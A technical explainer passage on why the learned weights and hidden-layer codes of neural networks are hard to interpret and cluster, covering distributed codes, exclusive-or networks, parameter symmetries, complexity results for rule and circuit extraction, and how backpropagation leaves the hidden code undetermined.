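# Why the learned weights and hidden-layer codes of neural networks are hard to interpret and to cluster

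## Weights, hidden activations and the kinds of code a layer can use

An artificial neural network is a function built from many simple units joined by weighted connections. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's answers are good enough. The result is a set of tables of unlabelled decimal numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to interpret such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The survey traces these attempts back to work on learned codes in the mid-1980s, and to researchers in the early 1990s who turned trained networks into finite state machines, devices with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each input.

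There are two things one might try to read: the weights themselves, and the activity they produce inside the network when an input arrives.

### From input to output

The standard small network has three layers. Input units hold the numbers that describe one case, for instance a loan applicant's income and age. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, and each output unit does the same with the activities of the hidden units. In a lightly simplified version of the notation used by Huynh (2012), in *Extracting Symbolic Representations Learned by Neural Networks*, the two steps are

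$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad o_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j v_{kj}\,a_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, $a_j$ is the activity (or activation) of hidden unit $j$, $v_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output unit $k$, and $o_k$ is the output of unit $k$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum; it acts like a weight from a unit whose activity is always 1.

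Suppose a network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden units, one with weights 2 and −1 and the other with weights −1 and 1. The weighted sums are 1 and 0, and the logistic function turns them into hidden activities of 0.73 and 0.50. With output weights of 2 and −2, the final sum is 0.46 and the output is 0.61. Modern networks have many layers and mostly use other nonlinearities, but they do the same kind of arithmetic throughout.

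A hidden layer recodes the input into a form the output units can use. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explained that a network without one tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs, while some tasks require the opposite. Its standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs 00 and 11 differ in every position but need the same output. A single hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on solves the problem by cancelling the output in that case.

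The hidden activation vector is the list of all hidden activities for one input, (0.73, 0.50) in the example. It can be treated as a point in activation space, which has one axis for each hidden unit. With two logistic units this space is a square, and with three it is a cube. With a hundred it can't be drawn, but distances between points can still be calculated. A whole data set produces a cloud of points. The network's output depends on the input only through its point in this space, so two inputs that land on the same point get the same output, even if the inputs are very different. A layer's hidden code is the way it assigns points to inputs.

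Training usually begins with small random weights. The network computes an output, and a formula measures how far it is from the target, typically by summing squared differences. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the total error most steeply. Backpropagation makes these steps practical because one backward sweep, which takes about as much computation as the forward one, gives the slope of the error for every weight. The error depends only on the outputs, so, as Huynh noted, training can settle on any hidden code that gets the outputs right. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much the hidden activations of small linear networks can vary while the function stays the same.

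### Local, sparse and dense

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local codes from distributed ones. In a local code each thing has its own unit, while in a distributed code each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) arranges codes on a scale by the average fraction of units active at one time. Local codes lie at the bottom of the scale and dense distributed codes at about one half. A sparse code is a distributed code near the low end, in which each thing activates a different small set of units, and these sets overlap.

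Coloured shapes make a convenient illustration, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four objects are enough.

| Object | Local code, 4 units | Sparse code, 6 units | Dense code, 2 units (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
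| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 |

In the sparse code, the six units stand for red, blue, green, circle, square and triangle, and any object activates two of them. A third of the units is a large share for a sparse code, but the share falls quickly as the vocabulary grows. With twenty colours and twenty shapes, forty units cover 400 objects, and one unit in twenty is active. A local code needs 400 units for the same objects. The dense code needs the fewest units, because $N$ on-off units have $2^N$ possible patterns. Nine units are enough for 400 objects.

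Learned codes are less tidy than this. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to copy eight input patterns, each with a single unit on, to eight matching outputs through only three hidden units. Three on-off units have exactly eight patterns, so plain binary numbers would have been enough, but the code the network learned also included half-values. The middle hidden unit was fully on for inputs two to five and off for the rest. A neighbouring unit was fully on for inputs three, four and seven, half on for one and six, and off for two, five and eight. The code works and is small enough to write out in full, but the only meaning one can give a hidden unit is a list of the inputs that turn it on.

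### What the connectionists saw in distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart were leading connectionists, researchers who modelled thought with networks of simple units. They conceded that local codes are easier to understand, but preferred distributed codes for what those codes could do.

One attraction of distributed codes was that they generalise automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a distributed code, this changes the weights on all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections mainly affect the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes more specific to chimpanzees. With a local code, only the weights on the chimpanzee unit change,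 so the designer has to add a separate process to generalise to gorillas.

Hinton and colleagues proposed recording the position of a dot on a plane with units that respond to large, overlapping zones, so that the set of active units identifies the position. They called this coarse coding. If the plane were instead divided into small separate zones with one unit each, accuracy, meaning the number of positions the code can tell apart along a line, would grow only with the square root of the number of units. With coarse coding, accuracy is proportional to $n\,r^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of units, $r$ is the radius of their zones and $k$ is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 32, even though each unit alone then locates the dot less precisely. The scheme breaks down when many dots are close together, and neighbouring positions tend to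 have similar effects on later layers even when the task doesn't require it.

Codes spread across many units also tolerate damage. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, describes a toy network that links a four-unit pattern for the sight of a rose to a four-unit pattern for its smell. Silencing one sight unit still leaves every smell unit moving in the right direction, at three quarters of its former strength. A larger simulation by Hinton and colleagues mapped twenty letter strings to twenty arbitrary meanings through twenty intermediate units, none of them reserved for a particular word, and reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced exactly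 the meaning of another word.

That robustness comes from redundancy, not from distribution alone. Without unit A, the dense code in the table cannot distinguish red from blue. The simulation could tolerate losing a unit because it had twenty units for twenty words, which five on-off units could have distinguished. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) distinguishes information split across groups of units from information that several separate groups each carry. Only the latter survives the loss of a group. Repeating information takes up units that could otherwise add capacity, so distributed codes trade capacity against robustness, though the two are often listed together as their advantages.

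Connectionists openly acknowledged that these advantages come with a drawback. In a distributed memory, each connection helps to store many patterns, so a given item has no single location.

### A pattern over many units can still be simple

A distributed code can be readable. The sparse code in the table is distributed and easy to read, and so is the dense code, in which A means blue and B means square. But a small change makes the dense code harder to read. Suppose B still means square, but A is active for the red square and the blue circle. The code still has two units, active half the time on average, and each object still has its own pattern. Neither unit alone now indicates colour, because an object is red when A and B agree and blue when they differ. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so no output unit that takes a weighted sum of A and B can pick out the red objects.

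Olah argues that the word "distributed" covers two strategies. One is composition, in which an object's pattern is built from parts that each mean something, so that 40 descriptions are enough for 400 objects. The other is superposition, which represents more features or items than there are units by letting their patterns overlap. Composition is easier to interpret, but it has two limits that a local code, with one unit per object, avoids. First, if a red circle and a blue square appear together, the units for red, blue, circle and square are all on, exactly as they would be for a red square and a blue circle. Second, no weighted sum of those four units can select red circles and blue squares while ignoring red squares and blue circles.

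A code can also be simple but look complicated because its parts do not line up with single units. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied networks that learn to classify data generated by a set of underlying variables. They proved that when the hidden layer has enough units, the part of the best possible code that affects the output is a linear mixture of those variables. Each unit may then respond to several variables, but the right weighted sum of units recovers each variable if enough is known about the variables. They also proved that each unit in the best code tracks exactly one variable if the classes generate variables that are non-negative and mostly small, the layer has exactly as many units as there are variables, activities cannot go below zero, and large activities are penalized. One would not expect this from the usual view that single-unit codes are wasteful.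 In simulations repeated from ten random starts, every set-up recovered the variables up to mixing, but only the combination of sparse data and non-negative units gave one variable per unit, and it did so slowly. These conditions are demanding, but the results show that whether a code is local or mixed depends on the data and the constraints, not simply on the use of a neural network.

### Turning activations into symbols

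People want readable accounts of trained networks for practical reasons. Huynh's dissertation gives the example of credit decisions, where the law requires a lender to give reasons for turning down an applicant. Training produces opaque matrices of floating-point numbers, and Huynh reported that methods for extracting symbolic descriptions from them, such as if-then rules or state machines, had given very limited results, often very large rule sets. Huynh partly blamed the distributed codes that backpropagation creates in the hidden layer, and observed that most earlier work had responded with increasingly sophisticated ways of clustering those codes.

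Clustering means sorting nearby points into groups and treating each group as a single symbol. In one of Huynh's small examples, a hidden unit takes the values 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.60 and 0.64 on six inputs. A method that merges values within about 0.1 of each other replaces these six numbers with two symbols, "low" and "high". The grouping is useful for writing rules if all points that share the same symbols lead to the same output.

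The result of clustering then depends on how the points are arranged. Huynh warns that when the regions are numerous or ambiguous, the extracted description is complex and verbose. A distributed code can still be easy to cluster. Both versions of the two-unit dense code put the four objects at the four corners of a square, where any reasonable method will find four clean clusters, even in the version that hides colour. Half-on units like those in the eight-pattern network make clustering harder because they leave points between the corners. A perfectly readable compositional code can also be hard to cluster, because it can produce too many groups. Forty units that each represent one colour or one shape give 400 separate groups of points.

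## Why a weight matrix cannot be read number by number

One can come close to reading the weights of a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. It adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and answers yes if the total is zero or more. Suppose a lender's perceptron has three on-off inputs, with weights of 3 for having a job, 2 for owning a home and −4 for a missed payment, and a bias of −1. An applicant with a job, no home and a missed payment scores 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, so the answer is no. Without the missed payment the score would rise by 4, and with a home it would rise by 2. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that this kind of reading works for every perceptron with on-off inputs. One can find the fewest inputs that must change to reverse a decision by ranking the possible changes by how far each would move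 the score toward the opposite answer, then making the largest first.

A hidden layer spoils the procedure, because a weight then affects the output only through what other units do. Take a hidden unit $j$ with weighted sum $z_j$ and activity $g(z_j)$, and let the output be a plain weighted sum of the hidden activities. If the weight $w_{ji}$ changes slightly, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial w_{ji}} = v_{kj}\; g'(z_j)\; x_i$$

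The factor $x_i$ is the input that the weight multiplies, so the weight has no effect when that input is zero. The slope $g'(z_j)$ depends on the hidden unit's summed input, $z_j$. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so a small change to a weight into a unit with a negative sum has no effect. The output weight $v_{kj}$ determines whether more activity in the unit raises or lowers the output.

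The other weights into the unit matter too, because they all contribute to $z_j$. For example, if a unit has three on-off inputs, each with a weight of 4, and a bias of −2, its sum is positive when at least one input is on. With a bias of −6, at least two must be on, and with −10, all three must be. The same three weights can therefore be used to test whether any, most or all of the inputs are on. And in a deep network, most weights connect two hidden units, so neither end has a label like "missed payment".

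### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is small enough to work through in full. Here are two networks that solve it, each with two ReLU hidden units:

$$\text{A:}\quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

$$\text{B:}\quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

| Input $x_1x_2$ | Hidden vector in A | Output of A | Hidden vector in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
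| 0 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every row. The weight from $x_1$ to the first hidden unit is 1 in both, but that unit compares the inputs in A and adds them in B. All four input weights in B are 1, so only the biases and output weights distinguish its two hidden units.

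The size of a weight also does not show how much it matters. In network A, the weight from $x_1$ to the second hidden unit is −1. Changing it to −100 leaves every entry in the table unchanged, because that unit already outputs 0 whenever $x_1$ is 1. The much smaller change to −0.5 gives the wrong output for 11.

The two networks group the inputs differently, which is the more serious problem for clustering hidden activations. Network A puts 00 and 11 on the same point, while network B puts 01 and 10 on the same point. A clustering method would find three groups in each network. The groups in A could be named "first input larger", "second input larger" and "equal", and those in B "none on", "one on" and "both on". Either set gives correct rules for exclusive-or, so the task does not determine even which inputs belong together.

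Training produces both solutions. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on exclusive-or, changing only the random starting weights. Of these, 296 reached the target of almost zero error. Ignoring differences in the order and scale of the hidden units, the researchers sorted these 296 into six types, which form two families. The 140 networks in one family respond only to the difference between the inputs, and so merge 00 with 11. The other 156 respond only to the sum, and so merge 01 with 10. A and B match two of the six types, with 83 and 34 networks, apart from scale, an added constant and the use of −1 for "off". The random starting weights determine which family a network ends up in. The task itself favours neither, since reversing the sign of one input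 and swapping the targets turns one family into the other.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

Networks A and B give the same outputs on the four inputs that define the task, but not on every input. When both inputs are 0.5, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. Even two networks that give the same output on every possible input can have different weights, because some changes to the weights leave a network's input-output function exactly the same. Such a change is called a parameter symmetry, and even a network with a single hidden layer has several kinds.

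The simplest symmetry is permutation. Swapping two hidden units, together with all the weights into and out of them, only changes the order of the terms in a sum, so the network's output stays the same. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ such equivalent orderings.

Some networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as the nonlinearity. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, one can reverse the sign of all the weights into a unit, its bias and its output weights, and the two reversals cancel. Each unit offers this choice independently, which gives $2^n$ combinations of signs. Together with the orderings, a tanh layer whose units are all different and all in use has

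$$n!\,\times\,2^n$$

equivalent settings. That is 8 for two units, about 3.7 billion for ten, and about $10^{188}$ for a hundred.

ReLU units do not allow the sign flip, but they allow rescaling. For any positive number $\alpha$,

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \frac{v}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)$$

so one can multiply the weights and bias into a unit by 100 and divide its output weights by 100. Since $\alpha$ can be any positive number and each unit has its own, even the smallest ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent settings.

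The remaining symmetries require spare units. One can replace a unit with two copies that have the same input weights if their output weights add up to the original. An output weight of 1 can become 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. In the second case, someone reading the copies separately would conclude that the same hidden quantity both raises and lowers the output. One can also add units that cancel, such as two with identical input weights and output weights of 5 and −5. Both may respond strongly to the input but together contribute nothing to the output.

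Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, one can also reverse the sign of every input weight of a ReLU unit without changing the network's output, if other units supply the missing linear term. A linear hidden layer allows even more changes, since the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear mixing of the units.

### What the symmetries do to the hidden code

Permuting hidden units or flipping a unit's sign preserves all distances between points in activation space, because permutation only relabels the axes and a sign flip mirrors one of them. Rescaling, copying or adding units changes these distances. Theiss and colleagues proved that any combination of the symmetries they catalogued affects hidden activations only by scaling a unit's activity, duplicating it, or adding further units.

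Rescaling the weights of Network A can change how its hidden vectors cluster without changing the function it computes. Multiplying the input weights of the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 moves the hidden vector for input 10 from (1, 0) to (10, 0) and leaves the others unchanged. Before the change, a method that merges points closer together than a fifth of the largest distance between any two points keeps input 01 separate. After it, the same method merges 01 with 00 and 11, which need the opposite output.

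Next, suppose we add two units to the original network A. Both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, and their output weights of 1 and −1 cancel. The hidden vector for 00 is now (0, 0, 0, 0) and the one for 11 is (0, 0, 2, 2), so the two inputs that shared a point are now the farthest apart. The closest pair is 01 and 10, as in network B. Scaling up the added units makes the distance between 01 and 10 arbitrarily small relative to the other distances. Someone studying the activations would conclude that the network counts how many inputs are 1, although the counting units have no effect on the output.

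The general result uses a standard summary of a hidden code, a table of the dot products between the hidden vectors for every pair of test inputs. Researchers compare two codes by correlating their tables. Theiss and colleagues studied how widely the correlation with a fixed reference table can vary among ReLU networks that compute the same function. They proved that the range widens with every added hidden unit until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input units, as is common with images, the correlation can usually come arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1 for any reference table. For $P$ test inputs, this takes at most $P(P-1)/2-1$ hidden units beyond the minimum, or 44 extra units for ten test inputs.

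These statements concern which networks exist, not which ones training finds. The same paper also considers, among all the weight settings for one function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under conditions that all six exclusive-or solutions meet, these settings share a single table of dot products. Units that contribute nothing drop out, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its part in the function. Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights, pushes training towards these settings but may not reach them. Minimising the sum of squares also only selects among networks that compute the same function, so it cannot be used to predict whether training will find A or B.

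Some combinations of weights are unchanged by the symmetries. Rescaling a ReLU unit, for example, does not change the length of its input weight vector multiplied by its output weight, and Theiss and colleagues used this product to compare their trained networks. In the mid-1990s, Alexander and Mozer matched all of a unit's incoming weights together to templates, which are regions of weight space that each correspond to a symbolic expression such as "at least two of these three". They showed how to find the best match efficiently. This method handles the example of the three 4s well because the template includes the bias. But it describes one unit at a time, and the description is only as readable as the unit's inputs. More recent methods split whole weight matrices into simpler parts.

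### How hard it is to extract a rule or a circuit

If one cannot read the weights directly, a computer might search them for a short description. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) was an early study of how much computation this kind of rule extraction takes. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For NP-complete problems, one can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a tractable way to find one, and most researchers believe none exists.

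Finding the shortest set of rules is hard even without a network. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues gave a simplified proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether $k$ if-then rules are enough to describe the "yes" cases in a complete list of inputs and their yes-or-no outputs. A trained network is a worse starting point, because the complete list for just 30 on-off inputs has over a billion rows.

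Even the shortest rule set can be very large. Extending network B in the same pattern gives a network with 20 hidden units that detects whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so each rule must mention all 20 inputs and covers only one case. The shortest rule set has 524,288 rules because if-then rules about single inputs cannot express the short description "an odd number are on".

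People often want to explain a single decision rather than the whole network. Barceló and colleagues compared how hard such explanations are to find for three kinds of model with on-off inputs. In their example, a system rejects a journal submission. A sufficient reason would be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, if the system rejects every such paper whatever its other features.

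| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most $k$ inputs reverse it? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs alone guarantee it? | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| Is there a guarantee using at most $k$ inputs? | NP-complete | tractable | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

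A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, a slight generalisation of a decision tree. A coNP-complete problem is like an NP-complete one, except that one can quickly check a counterexample instead of a solution. For $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems, even checking a proposed answer can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem, and #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions. Three of the four questions are harder for a network with a hidden layer than for a perceptron. The fourth, counting, is hard for both, so even a perceptron's readable weights do not make every question easy.

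Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, defined a circuit as a subset of a network's units and called it sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when the other units are removed. They proved that finding a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if the circuit must work for all inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete. Their 2024 paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, used similar results to challenge a common belief among cognitive scientists that complete access to a network's insides is a shortcut to understanding it.

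Unless NP-complete problems turn out to be tractable, no method can be both fast and correct for every network. This is a claim about the worst case, and the proofs construct such cases from units that act as logical operations. $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ acts as a logical "not", and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the second hidden unit of network B, acts as an "and". Enough of these units can encode any logical puzzle, so a fast method for answering questions about networks would also solve the puzzles quickly. Gradient descent on photographs or loan records may never produce networks like these, so the proofs don't settle how hard trained networks are to interpret. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that a more useful theory would identify what makes a network hard to interpret in practice.

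Adolfi and colleagues also accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing circuit-finding methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that fail on new inputs. This evidence is weaker than the proofs, because poor methods would fail in the same ways even on networks whose circuits are easy to find.

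Another way around the results is to ask an easier question. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is tractable to find a circuit that is sufficient for one input, along with at least one unit that the circuit needs. This can be done by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The circuit may still contain many useless units, and it may fail on other inputs. It is also tractable to find all the units that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another.

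Methods that don't guarantee a perfect answer can run on large models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which infers a graph of connections among a language model's neurons. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it compares. This is compatible with the hardness results, which only rule out a guarantee that such a method always finds the smallest circuit.

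### Explaining the recipe instead of the weights

The weights may be the wrong thing to explain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers understand the code well enough to teach it and to build variants of it, but Lillicrap and Kording knew no one who felt they understood the weights that well. They therefore proposed explaining a network by its architecture, the objective it minimises and its learning rule, and suggested that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn before asking how they work.

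Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, and any short list leaves out much that would improve play. They think recognising objects is like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. A network has to store such facts to use them. They cite attempts to shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. These attempts stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the small networks were not readable. If understanding requires a compact description, as they believe, then only the recipe for training the network is short enough to be understood.

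The argument is strong against a short, complete account of everything a large network has learned, but much weaker against partial accounts. A lender who must explain a refusal to one applicant does not need to compress the whole network, and the learning rule cannot explain the refusal because it is the same for every applicant. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a simplified model of how the brain controls eye movements could be useful for prediction, and that it may eventually be possible to understand a network trained on ImageNet, perhaps through an intermediate language that nobody has yet found.

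Knowing the architecture, objective and learning rule is also not enough to know which network one has. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network apparently just memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to get new ones right. All three stay the same throughout. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually drop when the change happens, so at least some trained networks become more compressible as they improve.

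A test on new examples would reveal that change without anyone looking inside the network. But tests only cover the inputs someone thinks to try, and networks A and B both give the right answer on all four inputs that define exclusive-or. In the experiment by Theiss and colleagues, the same recipe produced both of them, along with four other types and 704 networks that missed the error target. Nobody could tell from the recipe what a particular one of the 1,000 networks outputs at the midpoint between the four inputs, but anyone can calculate it from that network's nine weights and biases in a few lines of arithmetic.

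## Why backpropagation does not settle which hidden code is learned

The same training procedure can produce six types of exclusive-or network because the training set contains targets for the output units but not for the hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes hidden units as those whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Training has to use only the error at the outputs to determine when each hidden unit should be active.

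### How the error reaches a hidden unit

For one training example with targets $t_k$, the squared error is

$$E = \tfrac12\sum_k (o_k - t_k)^2$$

The backward pass starts at the output units and calculates how fast $E$ changes with each unit's summed input. This number is the unit's error signal, $\delta_k$. A logistic unit with output $o_k$ has slope $o_k(1-o_k)$, so

$$\delta_k = (o_k - t_k)\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

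A hidden unit can change the error only through the output units it feeds. Its own error signal therefore adds up theirs, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's slope:

$$\delta_j = a_j(1-a_j)\sum_k v_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

The slope of the error for a weight is the error signal of the unit it leads into, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step, of size $\varepsilon$, against that slope:

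$$\Delta v_{kj} = -\varepsilon\,\delta_k\,a_j, \qquad \Delta w_{ji} = -\varepsilon\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

In a deeper network, the same sum carries the error signals back one layer at a time.

The small network from the first section, with hidden activities of 0.73 and 0.50 and output weights of 2 and −2, had an output of 0.61. If the target is 1, the output unit's error signal is (0.61 − 1) × 0.61 × 0.39, or about −0.092. The first hidden unit's signal is 2 × (−0.092) × 0.20 = −0.036, and the second's is −2 × (−0.092) × 0.25 = 0.046. With $\varepsilon = 1$, both weights into the first unit rise by 0.036 and both weights into the second fall by 0.046. The first unit becomes more active and the second less active, and both changes raise the output towards 1.

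Every hidden unit with a nonzero output weight and a nonzero slope gets a share of the same correction, unless the contributions from several outputs cancel. The formulas contain no term that compares hidden units with each other or favors units that represent a single thing. Once the output error is zero, all the error signals are zero, so the hidden code stops changing, whatever it is.

An even smaller case shows how backpropagation divides the correction among hidden units. Suppose one input, always equal to 1, feeds two linear hidden units, whose activity is their summed input. The output is $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$ and the target is 1. Both weights of the first unit start at 0.1, and both weights of the second start at 0.2. Each step multiplies all four weights by the same factor, so the second unit's weights stay twice as large as the first's. Training ends with weights of about 0.45 and 0.89.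 The first unit then supplies a fifth of the output and the second four fifths, although either could have supplied all of it. If all four weights had started at 0.1, each unit would have supplied half. With a hundred units whose weights started at similar sizes, each would supply about a hundredth.

The units must also start with different weights to learn different things. Hinton (1986) pointed out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that two units with the same connections and the same starting weights always receive the same updates. Training therefore begins with small random weights, and chance differences in those weights can affect the final code.

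Sometimes the task itself requires several units to share one concept. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network with six on-off inputs and two hidden units to detect patterns that are symmetric about the middle. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image inputs are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric pattern adds up to zero and a negative bias keeps the unit off. The sizes are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side gives a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. The two units have the same weights with the signs reversed, so each detects a different 28 of the 56 asymmetric patterns. This solution is fully readable, but neither unit alone stands for "asymmetric". A single logistic unit could not detect all 56, because it would have to turn on for both positive and negative sums.

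### Linear networks with the same function and different codes

Networks with two layers of weights and linear hidden units are simple enough to work out exactly which codes are possible. If $W_1$ is the table of weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ the table of weights out of it, the hidden vector is $h = W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. Now take any invertible matrix $Q$ and replace the weights as follows:

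$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}$$

The output is unchanged because $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1 = W_2W_1$, but every hidden vector changes from $h$ to $Qh$.

Suppose the network has to copy two inputs, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), to two outputs. The simplest solution gives each input its own hidden unit. One alternative rotates this local code by 45 degrees, and another squeezes the two hidden vectors together:

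$$Q_{\text{rotate}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.71 & -0.71\\ 0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_{\text{squeeze}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Code | Hidden vector for A | Hidden vector for B | Weights into output 1 | Weights into output 2 | Distance from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
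| Squeezed | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, −9) | (0, 10) | 0.14 |

All three networks copy every input perfectly, including inputs other than A and B. The error signals are zero in all three, so gradient descent would stop at any of them.

In the rotated network, both units help represent both inputs, so the code is distributed. The distances are the same as in the local code, so a method that clusters whole hidden vectors would find the same groups. A method that examines one unit at a time would not, because the second unit's activity is 0.71 for both inputs. Squeezing hinders both kinds of method because it reduces the distance between A and B to a tenth of what it was.

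Braun and colleagues illustrated the range of possible codes with a set of items arranged in a tree. Each item's input is a random vector, and its target marks the branches it belongs to. If the network only has to produce the right output, the hidden layer must preserve the information the output weights need but can otherwise take almost any shape. The researchers chose weights for which the items' hidden vectors together form the outline of an elephant. The table of similarities between these vectors has a clear structure, but it is unrelated to the tree.

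In one experiment, the network's weights drifted at random through settings that all produce the same outputs. A linear decoder trained to read the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate. An interpretation fitted to one set of weights can therefore fail on another, even though the network's behaviour has not changed.

Also requiring the smallest possible sum of squared weights narrows the choice. As in the exclusive-or networks, this fixes the dot products between hidden vectors, and therefore how similar A's code is to B's. In the tree example, these similarities combine the structure of the tree with accidental resemblances among the random input vectors. The requirement does not determine what any one unit represents, because rotating the hidden vectors changes neither their dot products nor the sum of squared weights. For example, the local and rotated networks in the table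 both have a sum of 4.

### Which kinds of noise constrain the code

A network in a brain or a computer chip must tolerate some noise, which might favour certain codes over others. Braun and colleagues found that the effect depends on where the noise enters. Independent random noise on the inputs, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each input, adds on average

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$$

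to the error, where the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. This depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ does not change. Robustness to input noise can therefore favour one input-output function over another, but not one hidden code over another for the same function. Performance on new examples does not constrain the hidden code either, for the same reason.

Noise in the weights is different. The output weights multiply any error in the input weights, while the hidden activities multiply any error in the output weights. With suitably scaled noise, the added error therefore grows with

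$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$$

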